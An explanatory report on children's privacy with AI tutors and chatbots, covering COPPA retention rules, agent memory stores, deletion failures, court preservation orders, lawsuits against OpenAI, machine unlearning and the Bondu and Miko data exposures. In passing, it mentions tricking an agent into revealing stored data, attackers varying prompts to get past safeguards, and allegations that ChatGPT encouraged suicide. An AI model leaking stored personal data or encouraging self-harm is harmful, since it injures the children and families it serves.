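The government's best argument against Amazon was that Alexa needed a child's request for only a few seconds. An AI tutor can need a note about a pupil's trouble with silent letters for months, because it uses the note to improve later lessons. But it can teach her to read without keeping what she says about her family, so the government's argument still applies to those remarks.

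The "Remember This" feature looks more like an agent's memory than the recordings do, but the government mentioned it in one sentence of the complaint and brought no separate charge over it. The child also chose what Alexa should remember, whereas in many agents the model selects what to store.

The precedent is weakest on text that the agent writes itself. A note such as "seems anxious, keep sessions short" is the model's inference, not a copy of what the child said, as a transcript is. Under terms like Amazon's, the vendor could argue that the note is derived data, which it may keep using if it created the note before the deletion. The mother could argue that the note is information about her daughter, which the vendor must delete. Her reading seems better when the note is stored under the child's name, but no judge has had to decide the question.

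Amazon also stored the data itself. The tutor's vendor depends on a model provider and other suppliers, so it has to get each of them to delete their copies.

### The retention rule since 2025

The version of the COPPA Rule that applied to Amazon only required operators to keep children's data no longer than reasonably necessary. The FTC has said that this already ruled out indefinite storage. The amended text, in the eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, expressly bans indefinite storage and also requires operators to publish a retention policy, but it sets no maximum period.

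During the public comment period, Epic Games and others asked to keep players' scores and creations indefinitely. The certification program kidSAFE asked for the same for products that parents had bought for life, and a few commenters asked about data that a parent or child had told the operator to keep. The FTC made no exceptions. An operator may keep data for a set time after the child last used the service if it has a business need and its policy explains this, but it may not keep the data permanently, even if a parent asks it to.

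The FTC dropped a proposed ban on keeping data for a "secondary purpose" because the phrase had confused commenters. An operator may keep data to improve its service or personalize content, as long as it discloses each purpose, the business need for keeping the data, and a date for deleting it.

*What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, by Newby, Razmazma and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, says that a promise to keep data "for as long as necessary" is too vague for a retention policy. It adds that the policy must be part of the online notice, so a link to a separate policy is not enough. The article also cites a case against Kurbo, in which the FTC objected to the company keeping children's data for three years whether or not their accounts were active.

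Counting from the child's last use suits an app that children abandon. It works badly for a tutor that a pupil uses from the age of six to 12, because the vendor could keep a remark from first grade for more than six years. The vendor should count from the date it stored each item. One possible schedule is:

| Data | Purpose | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recording | Transcribing what she reads aloud | Immediately after transcription |
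| Transcript | Correcting the tutor's errors | After 30 days |
| Notes on reading | Choosing her next lessons | At the end of the school year |
| Remarks about her family | None | Never saved in notes; removed with the transcript |
| Backups | Recovering from a failure | After 30 days |

The FTC estimated that an operator would need about ten hours to write a retention policy. That seems low for an agent's vendor, which must first find out where its software stores what children say.

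### Where one sentence goes

On Monday 2 March the ten-year-old tells the tutor, "I didn't read last night because my mom's in the hospital and I'm at my grandma's." If the vendor has not adopted the schedule above, its software could store the remark in six places:

| Store | What it is for | What it now holds |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Reviewing sessions | Her exact words, with the time and her pupil number |
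| Summary | Giving the model the gist of earlier sessions | "Did not read at home. Family illness." |
| Stored facts | Personalizing later sessions | "Mother in hospital. Staying with grandmother." |
| Embeddings | Searching old sessions by meaning | A list of numbers, usually next to a copy of the passage |
| Tool log | Checking what the agent did | The message it sent her teacher about the missed reading |
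| Backups | Recovering after a failure | Copies of everything above |

An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a model calculates from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two lists, *a* and *b*, software commonly uses cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In an invented example with only three numbers per list, the pupil's remark is (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) and a passage about silent letters is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). A week later the tutor searches its memory for "why is she tired today?", which becomes (0.7, 0.2, 0.7). The remark scores 0.99 and the passage scores 0.42, so the software puts the remark into the model's context, although the remark shares no important word with the search.

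Researchers have trained software that can recover much of a short passage from its embedding, the numbers that represent the text, even though embeddings look anonymous. A vendor that deletes the text but keeps the embedding may therefore not have deleted the remark. Outsiders may also be able to trick an agent into revealing what it has stored, a risk researchers have measured in tests of data leaks.

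The model provider may hold further copies. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Some features also save "application state", the data they need to complete a task. A vendor that asks only about logs could miss the application state.

An agent's memory can also keep information in a provider's logs past the stated retention period. If the tutor reads the note about the hospital at the start of every session, its software sends the provider a new copy each day, and the provider keeps each copy for 30 days. The provider would then hold the information for as long as it stays in the tutor's memory, plus 30 days.

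### A mother's deletion request

On Friday 20 March, the pupil's mother asks the vendor to delete what her daughter said about the family. The vendor has to make sure that she is the parent. If the district consented on parents' behalf, the vendor may have no record of who the parents are and may need the district to confirm that she is one.

COPPA lets an operator end a child's service after a parent orders the child's data deleted. If a vendor can only erase whole accounts, a parent might therefore have to choose between leaving a child's remark on record and losing the child's tutor. Vendors should let parents delete single items.

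The request can then fail in several ways:

1. The vendor deletes the voice recording and keeps the transcript, as Amazon did.
2. The mother types her request into the tutor, and the model replies that it has forgotten the remark, but no software deletes anything.
3. The software deletes the stored fact but not the summary, because the summary combines several sessions and has no link to the remark.
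4. An employee searches for "hospital" and misses "family illness".
5. The software removes the passage and leaves its embedding in the search index.
6. An engineer restores an old backup after a fault, and the remark returns.
7. The teacher replies to the tutor's message with "I hope her mom is better", and the tutor saves a new note.

The vendor can prevent most of these failures by giving each of the pupil's remarks an identifier and attaching that identifier to every summary, fact, embedding and log entry that draws on the remark. To delete a remark, the software removes everything with its identifier. If a summary draws on several remarks, the software can rewrite it from the others. The vendor also needs to keep a list of past deletions, containing only identifiers, and repeat those deletions whenever it restores a backup.

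Identifiers do not prevent the seventh failure, because the teacher's reply is new text. The vendor would need a filter that checks each note before the software saves it and rejects anything about a family's health. A school can also restrict memory through its contract, and the 2026 Microsoft agreement with the teachers' unions addresses such restrictions.

Even if everything works, some copies will remain for a while. The tutor last sent the note to the model provider on 19 March, so a 30-day log, or a backup made that night and kept for 30 days, would hold it until 18 April. That is 47 days after the pupil spoke and 29 days after her mother's request. The vendor should give the mother that date instead of telling her that the remark is gone.

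It should also test the deletion process. An employee can create a fictional pupil, have her tell the tutor something distinctive, request deletion and then search every data store for it, including a restored backup. Regular tests like this might have shown Amazon in 2018 that it had not fixed its problem with location data.

### When a court forbids deletion

In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep data that its users had deleted. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused in January to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete.

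OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and segregate all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it, and it made no exception for children. OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, but he refused on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). Stein thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

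The effect on a user depended on the type of account, as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains:

| OpenAI had to preserve deleted data from | The order did not affect |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| Developers using its models on ordinary terms | Developers using zero data retention |

The tutor's vendor would normally be a developer. On ordinary terms, OpenAI would have kept the pupil's remark after the 30 days, whatever the vendor had promised her mother. Under zero data retention, OpenAI had no stored data to preserve. OpenAI does store enterprise chats, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them. A judge in another case could decide otherwise.

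Wang's order lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), signed in October, ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to website domains listed by the news organizations.

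On 22 October OpenAI said it was still holding user data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it would not hand the data over at that time. The next month it was fighting a demand for 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI said it was removing identifying details from those chats. Even without names, a remark about a mother's illness and a grandmother's house might still identify a family to someone who knows them.

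Wang's order had no end date, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a timeframe for deletion. A vendor under a similar order could move the child's data to separate storage, stop using it, and tell her mother that it will delete the data when the court allows. Zero data retention at the provider would not help if the order were against the vendor, because the vendor keeps the transcripts and notes in its own databases.

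### Zero data retention in 2026

Since June 2026 zero data retention has become harder to get for some of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention period for its most capable models from 9 June, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic argues that it can detect some attacks only by looking across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards.

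Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in limited circumstances, such as when automated systems flag possible harm, and Anthropic logs each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The systems might flag a child's remark about violence at home, so a vendor should not promise parents that every copy will be gone after 30 days.

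Business customers objected, and in early September the trade publication CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a narrower change. Thirty-day retention remains the default, and the list of models now includes Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can use zero data retention for "their own internal business applications" as a temporary measure until Anthropic introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

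A tutor for schoolchildren does not appear to be an internal business application. Anthropic may let some companies that build products on its models offer zero data retention to their own business customers, but each company needs an agreement. A vendor without an agreement can use earlier Claude models, which remain available with zero data retention to eligible customers. A reading tutor probably does not need the most capable model.

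OpenAI decided to keep offering zero data retention. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a signal giving the type of problem. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting, an exception that matters for a tutor that accepts photos of homework.

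OpenAI's content-storage arrangement changes where the data is kept but does not delete it. If the tutor's vendor stores a series of conversations for automated systems to check, it would need to include this additional store of children's words in its retention policy and search it when a parent asks for deletion.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's zero-retention terms protect a child who uses an ordinary consumer account. OpenAI's terms do not cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026), and Anthropic already stores conversations on its consumer plans. If a teacher replaced the district's tutor with a personal chatbot account, the pupils would lose the protection of the vendor's contract.

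## The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI: training on children's conversations

No vendor contract protects a child who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account, and by default OpenAI may train its models on what she types. In 2026 ten states and a mother from Hawaii sued the company. The mother and several of the states allege that OpenAI collected children's conversations without valid consent. News reports up to mid-November mentioned no ruling on these claims.

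### What OpenAI's policies allow

OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 from ChatGPT and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. According to Florida's complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for training unless the user changes a setting. ChatGPT has also had a memory feature since 2024, which was on by default at launch. Florida alleges that OpenAI collects data even from people who chat without an account, before they or their parents have seen any terms.

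In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls. A parent who links her account to her teenager's can switch off memory and stop OpenAI from training on the teenager's chats. This is an opt-out, so it protects only children whose parents know to use it. COPPA requires opt-in consent from parents for children under 13, but it does not protect users aged 13 to 17, which is why some lawsuits rely on state law.

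Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from companies that build products on its models unless those companies agree. The reading tutor's pupils would therefore normally have more protection than a child who opens ChatGPT at home.

### The class action

On 13 October 2026 a mother, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of her two children. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) describes how they used ChatGPT. The 12-year-old girl first asked about dinner and homework, then uploaded selfies because she was worried about acne and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her 16-year-old brother asked for relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself and his surroundings. Doe alleges that ChatGPT's memory, follow-up questions and imitation of users' style encouraged them to reveal more. Law360's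 *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports that she also alleges OpenAI used such data for training.

Only governments can enforce COPPA, so Doe relies on California law. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes her lawyers' argument. Under one California statute, a minor's claim that a parent has consented "shall not be considered to be consent". Another prevents minors from delegating a power or making a contract about personal property outside their immediate possession or control. The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT's terms, including the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, were void from the start for anyone under 18.

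This theory avoids the question of actual knowledge, which was central to the TikTok case. The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" while under 18 and has given ChatGPT any data since November 2022, regardless of the age they entered.

In California, a contract with a minor generally binds both sides until the minor cancels it. Doe has to show that ChatGPT's terms belong to the narrower group of contracts that are void from the beginning. A judge might doubt that a conversation is personal property, or that agreeing to the terms delegates a power. Her lawyers call applying these laws "straightforward", but acknowledge that nobody has asked California courts to apply them to an AI company before.

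OpenAI could also argue that COPPA blocks the claim, because COPPA forbids states to impose inconsistent liability. In a 2023 case against Google, the federal appeals court that covers California held that COPPA permits state claims that match its own requirements. Doe's claim goes beyond those requirements because it covers teenagers, whom COPPA does not protect.

Doe wants restitution, punitive damages and a share of OpenAI's equity or its cash value. Her lawyers compare the children's data to stolen grapes made into wine, and argue that the owner of the grapes should get the value of the wine. Each child's award would depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) they contributed.

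The award would also depend on the number of tokens by which the court divided OpenAI's value, which the lawyers put at $1 trillion. For a child who typed 200,000 tokens, dividing by 15 trillion tokens of training text would give a share of about $13,000. Dividing by the 200 trillion tokens that a billion such users would type would give $1,000. Both calculations assume that all of the company's value comes from text and none from chips, software or staff, so even a sympathetic court would probably award less.

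### The state suits

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The complaints focus on physical and psychological harm, alleging for example that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. A secondary claim is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify children.

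Arkansas sued OpenAI partly under the state's Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state accuses the company of collecting children's data without proper age checks and keeping it too long. According to IAPP, the state also alleges that OpenAI collected data for targeted advertising and collected data that did not fit the context of the service or the company's relationship with the child.

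Arkansas could extend its claim about context to training by arguing that a child who asks for help with fractions does not expect her words to help build a commercial model. OpenAI could answer that most online services learn from their users. If the court agreed with Arkansas, a parent's permission might not be enough, because IAPP describes this as collection that the law bans. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation.

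Montana relies on its general consumer privacy law, which has added protections for minors. It alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise locations without consent and used "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine a user's free choice. The law requires a company to get consent before it uses a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of a service. That rule also affects data collection, because a child who talks for longer reveals more. Parents cannot bring this claim themselves, because Montana Code Annotated's *30-14-2817. Enforcement* (2025) gives the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce the law.

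Florida had sued in June. One count alleges COPPA violations under a state law that treats breaking certain other consumer protection laws as an unfair practice. It claims that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI didn't notify their parents or get verifiable consent. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 until the company meets COPPA's requirements.

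Florida's case is weakest on actual knowledge. The state alleges that OpenAI knows children under 13 use ChatGPT and can type a false birthdate. That is knowledge about users in general, which is weaker evidence than the parents' letters and moderators' labels in the TikTok complaint. Florida might find similar evidence in OpenAI's records, including the results of its age checks.

The suits also differ on whether a teenager's own agreement counts:

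| Legal basis | A 12-year-old's click | A 16-year-old's click |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA, as used by Florida | Not enough; her parent must consent, if OpenAI has actual knowledge of her age | Outside the law |
| Montana's rule on features that extend use | Not enough; her parent must consent | Can be enough |
| California contract law, as Doe reads it | Not enough | Not enough |

A company that wanted to satisfy all three would need to reach a parent of every user under 18.

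Oregon sued OpenAI in November over child safety (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). Kentucky had brought a privacy claim against another chatbot company in January, eight days after the state's privacy law took effect. It alleged that the company had unfairly collected and exploited children's data, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

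### The FTC's demands and OpenAI's replies

On the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios report quoted by IAPP. Such a demand opens or advances an investigation and is not an accusation of lawbreaking. The FTC had already opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general began an investigation of OpenAI covering its handling of consumer data, according to Miller (2026), *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*.

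OpenAI disagrees with the states' allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and break reminders that it released in August. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI called its age-specific protections "industry-leading" and added that "no system can be perfect". It has also argued that lawsuits could push teenagers towards services with fewer safeguards. These replies address safety but not the claims about consent and training. When Bot Mutiny reported on the class action the day after Doe filed it, OpenAI had not yet responded in court.

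### When training needs separate consent

In its commentary on the amended COPPA Rule, the FTC said that disclosing a child's personal information to train or develop AI is not integral to a service. An operator therefore needs separate verifiable parental consent for such disclosures (Akin, *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children*, 2025). A court could give the commentary weight but would not have to follow it.

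The statement does not cover a company that trains on data it collected itself, because that company discloses nothing to a third party. The company would still have to notify parents and get their consent to the training, but it could include this in its general consent request. A parent who objected might then have to keep her child off the service.

Most of the claims against OpenAI concern this kind of training, because children type directly into ChatGPT. The FTC's statement would add little to a COPPA case about those conversations, but it matters more for a company such as the tutor's vendor, which sends children's words to someone else's model. The table applies the Rule to four arrangements, assuming parents give consent themselves.

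| Who trains on the pupil's words | Is there a disclosure? | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the model provider only returns an answer | Probably not, because the provider supports internal operations | General consent |
| The model provider, to improve its own models | Yes | General and separate consent |
| The vendor, to improve the tutor | No | General consent, if the notice describes the use |
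| The vendor, which then sells the trained model | Unclear | At least general consent |

The answer in the last row depends on whether a trained model contains personal information. If a buyer could make the model repeat a child's name and school, selling the model would look like disclosing that information. If the model had only learned that children often misread "knight", there would be little to disclose. The FTC has not explained how to distinguish these cases, and the vendor might not know which kind of model it has.

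If a district consents in place of parents, the limits from the Edmodo case also apply, so the district could not authorize training a general model for sale. A contractual ban on training can spare a district arguments about what counts as educational. The 2026 Microsoft agreement with the teachers' unions addresses such a ban.

### Orders to destroy models

A company that has unlawfully trained on children's data still benefits from that training after it deletes the conversations. A model deletion order addresses this by requiring the company to destroy models or algorithms built from unlawfully obtained data.

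The leading COPPA example is the 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they collected children's data without proper notice or parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly from it. The Edmodo order used the same remedy a year later, but Amazon's settlement over Alexa did not.

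| Settlement | Main COPPA problem | What happens to models |
|---|---|---|
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected data without valid consent | Destroy them |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected data without valid consent | Destroy them within 90 days |
| Amazon, 2023 | Kept data too long and did not fully delete it | Keep those built before the deletion |

The pattern suggests that a company loses its models if it should never have collected the data, but keeps them if it collected the data lawfully and kept it too long. Three settlements are weak evidence for a rule, and none of the companies contested its order in court. If the pattern holds, the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Kurbo and Edmodo, because they allege that OpenAI lacked valid consent from the start.

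Applying the Kurbo terms to ChatGPT would have far larger consequences. Kurbo was a small app and Edmodo had already closed its American service, so neither order disrupted a widely used product. A rule covering any model developed "in part" from children's data could require OpenAI to destroy a model used by hundreds of millions of adults because its training text included some children's chats. A judge would probably look for a narrower remedy. IAPP lists data deletion among the states' demands, and Doe wants a share of the models' value instead of their destruction.

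A narrower remedy would require OpenAI to leave children's conversations out of future training and withdraw the affected models as newer ones replace them. Developers replace models often, so the delay might be short. But a developer may build a new model by continuing to train an old one, or by training it on text that the old one wrote, so the children's data could keep influencing models that never processed it directly. An order would need to cover these models too and require the company to record which model came from which.

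### Whether a model can forget one child

Software can erase the database row that holds a pupil's remark, but a model has no such row. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly after each batch of text, and every later adjustment builds on the earlier ones. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model.

The only sure way to remove data from a trained model is to train it again without that data, which is very expensive for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, made retraining faster by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove one person's data, they retrained only the model that had used it. On a set of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as starting again. The method does not suit large language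 models well, because each separate model learns from less text and performs worse.

Most research on language models therefore uses approximate methods. The developer trains the model a little more to make the unwanted text less likely, usually while also training it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. *TOFU* (Maini et al., 2024) tested such methods by teaching a model 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, then trying to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. None of the basic methods tested produced a model that behaved as if it had never learned about those authors.

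A model that stops giving an answer may still hold the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve models' general abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% when the models' numbers were rounded to four bits each, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts that could not be guessed from the first group.

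These experiments concern facts that researchers knew the model had learned. A remark that a child made once, in a training set of trillions of words, is much less likely to be extractable. Repetition makes extraction more likely: Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

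An agent's software resends the pupil's record and notes with each call to the model, so repetition is likely. If the provider trained on those calls without removing duplicates, the note about her mother's illness could appear hundreds of times in the training data. A provider that trains on agents' traffic should remove repeated passages first, which lowers the risk but does not replace consent.

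The pupil's mother would have no good way to check whether unlearning had worked. If she asked the model about her daughter and got no answer, the experiments show that this would be only weak evidence of success. The company would need records of which conversations went into which model, and few outsiders could verify them. There is more reason to doubt a promise to remove a child's data from a large trained model than a promise to delete her transcript.

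Removing a child's data is easier with smaller models. Suppose the tutor's vendor trains its own model on reading errors from 5,000 consenting pupils, to predict which word a child will misread next, and training takes one night. On the first of each month, the vendor can retrain the model from scratch without the data of pupils whose parents have withdrawn consent, then destroy the old version. If a mother withdraws consent on 20 March, the vendor can tell her that the model will contain nothing from her daughter after 1 April. This is true only if the vendor starts from a base model that was never trained on the pupils' data and doesn't use the old model's output as training text.

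## Ed, Bondu and Miko: AI assistants made for children

A vendor needs staff to retrain a model every month or to delete a note when a mother asks. AllHere, the start-up that built the AI assistant Ed for the Los Angeles school district, lost most of its staff three months after the launch. Ed is the closest real counterpart to the reading tutor because it drew on pupils' school records. Bondu and Miko sell AI toys directly to families.

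### Ed in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, introduced Ed in March 2024. Pupils could ask Ed, which appeared on screen as a cartoon sun, about their grades, attendance or assignments. AllHere supplied the software under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years. The software connected to several of the district's data systems, including one that tracked special education services.

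That summer Chris Whiteley, AllHere's former senior director of software engineering, took his concerns to the district's inspector general and to The 74, an education news site. He alleged that Ed's software put pupils' personal information into every prompt, even when the question did not call for it. He also alleged that AllHere shared those prompts with companies that did not need them, and that seven in eight requests went to servers abroad, including in Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

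If Whiteley is right, a pupil who asked when the library closed would have sent out her personal details with the question. Developers may choose this design because attaching the same data to every prompt is easier than working out what each question needs. But if only one of a pupil's ten questions concerns her attendance, her details leave the district's systems ten times instead of once.

Whiteley's claims are specific enough to check against AllHere's logs, but they are one former employee's account. The district replied that it took them seriously and would do whatever was needed to protect pupils' data. Its inspector general opened an investigation.

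By then AllHere was collapsing. In June 2024 it furloughed most of its employees, its chief executive left, and the district switched off the chatbot. AllHere filed for liquidation in August. In November federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million by inflating the company's revenue and list of customers. The charges do not cover the handling of pupils' data.

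The collapse also made Whiteley's allegations harder to resolve. Inspectors need engineers who understand the system to find out where the prompts went, and a district can't get its data deleted without someone who has access to it.

### Bondu's open portal

Bondu, a San Francisco company, markets a talking stuffed toy to children aged three to nine. In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis opened a Bondu web portal with an ordinary Gmail account. Within minutes they could read virtually every conversation children had with the toy, more than 50,000 transcripts. Senator Maggie Hassan, writing for Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), described their findings in a letter to Bondu's chief executive, drawing on reporting by WIRED magazine.

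Parents could use the portal to read their child's conversations, and Bondu's staff used it to monitor the product. Google's login confirmed that a visitor controlled a particular email address. Bondu's software should then have checked which child, if any, was linked to that address before showing anything, but it didn't. In a correct design, the server keeps a list linking each parent to their own children and refuses every other request. Bondu could have found the flaw by opening a new Gmail account and trying to read a stranger's transcript.

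The company had assured parents that it used "encryption and secure authentication" and that only authorized members of its core team could see personal data. Encryption does not protect the files if the portal decrypts them for anyone who logs in. One of the researchers reported that the whole team had access because they shared customer support work, so the promise about staff was not very restrictive either.

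The portal held children's names and birthdates, the names of family members, and each child's likes and dislikes. Bondu kept this information so the toy could refer to it in later conversations, the same reason the reading tutor keeps notes. According to WIRED, Bondu deleted the sound recordings after a short time but kept the transcripts.

The researchers also found signs that the toy relied on models from Google and OpenAI. Bondu confirmed that it sent relevant parts of conversations to outside AI services, which generated replies and ran safety checks. It told WIRED that it tried to send as little as possible and used business terms under which the providers do not train on the data. Under those terms, the providers probably count as providing support for internal operations, so Bondu would not need separate consent to share the data with them.

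Bondu took the portal offline within minutes of hearing from the researchers and reopened it the next day with proper access checks. It reported no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Hassan asked for the basis of that finding, which matters because a company that did not record who opened each transcript would find no evidence even if others had used the flaw.

Two of Hassan's other questions apply to any agent that talks with children. In one, she asked what protection Bondu gives a child who plays with another family's toy. If a visiting friend tells the toy about her parents' divorce, Bondu has collected her words without her parents' consent, and the toy's owners cannot consent for her. A vendor could limit the damage by not saving anything about family matters, whoever seems to be speaking.

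Hassan also asked whether Bondu reviews data before a parent deletes it, in case it contains evidence of a crime. Such a review is in tension with the parent's right to deletion. An abusive parent could use that right to destroy the child's account of the abuse, but if staff reviewed every transcript, strangers would read the conversations of children whose parents only want privacy. Automated checks during each conversation would intrude less, since staff would see only the few conversations that the software flagged.

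### Miko's spoken replies

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Miko, which makes a small AI robot, how it protected children. Their staff then tested a Miko 3 by capturing the traffic between the robot and the company's servers. They found what appeared to be all of the robot's audio replies, going back to December 2025, in a dataset that anyone could download. *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Blumenthal's office, reports that the files covered thousands of conversations, possibly tens of thousands, and that many included children's names. Miko took the dataset down after receiving the senators' letter.

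Miko denied that it had leaked any user data and said it did not store recordings of children's voices. The second claim could be true, because the files contained the robot's half of each conversation. But an AI assistant's replies tend to repeat what the child said. If a girl tells a robot that she is sad about her mother, it might answer, "I'm sorry your mom is in the hospital, Maya. Do you like staying at Grandma's?" From that reply alone, a stranger would learn the girl's name, that her mother is in the hospital, and that she is staying with her grandmother.

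Miko could argue that the COPPA Rule does not cover an unlabeled audio file, because a first name alone does not count as an identifier. That argument fails for any file whose name or folder contains a device number. Miko could also have easily avoided the problem by deleting each reply as soon as the robot had played it. The reading tutor's vendor should apply the same access controls and deletion dates to the tutor's words as to the pupil's.

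### What authorities have done about AI toys

No fine or court order appears to have followed the Bondu or Miko exposures. The senators can demand answers and publicize them, but cannot penalize a company. The FTC's closest precedent is its case against the robot maker Apitor. Bondu's exposure came three months before companies had to comply with the amended COPPA Rule. The older version already required reasonable security for children's data, though, so the FTC could have brought a case.

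In November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companies from making, distributing or selling toys with built-in, internet-connected AI chatbots for five years. Each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The law takes effect after the holiday shopping season.

Hochul's stated concern was what the toys tell children, including "harmful things" and explicit talk, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. The ban will also prevent some data collection, since fewer of these toys will reach children. But it targets manufacturers and sellers, so families may keep using toys they already own, and COPPA will remain the main protection for the data those toys collect.

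### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A Delaware bankruptcy court is due to decide in December 2026 who will own Character.AI's user conversations, one of the largest collections of private conversations with AI. Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

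Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put substantially all of its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections in any sale. They were concerned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The standard contract that Character.AI then offered to bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

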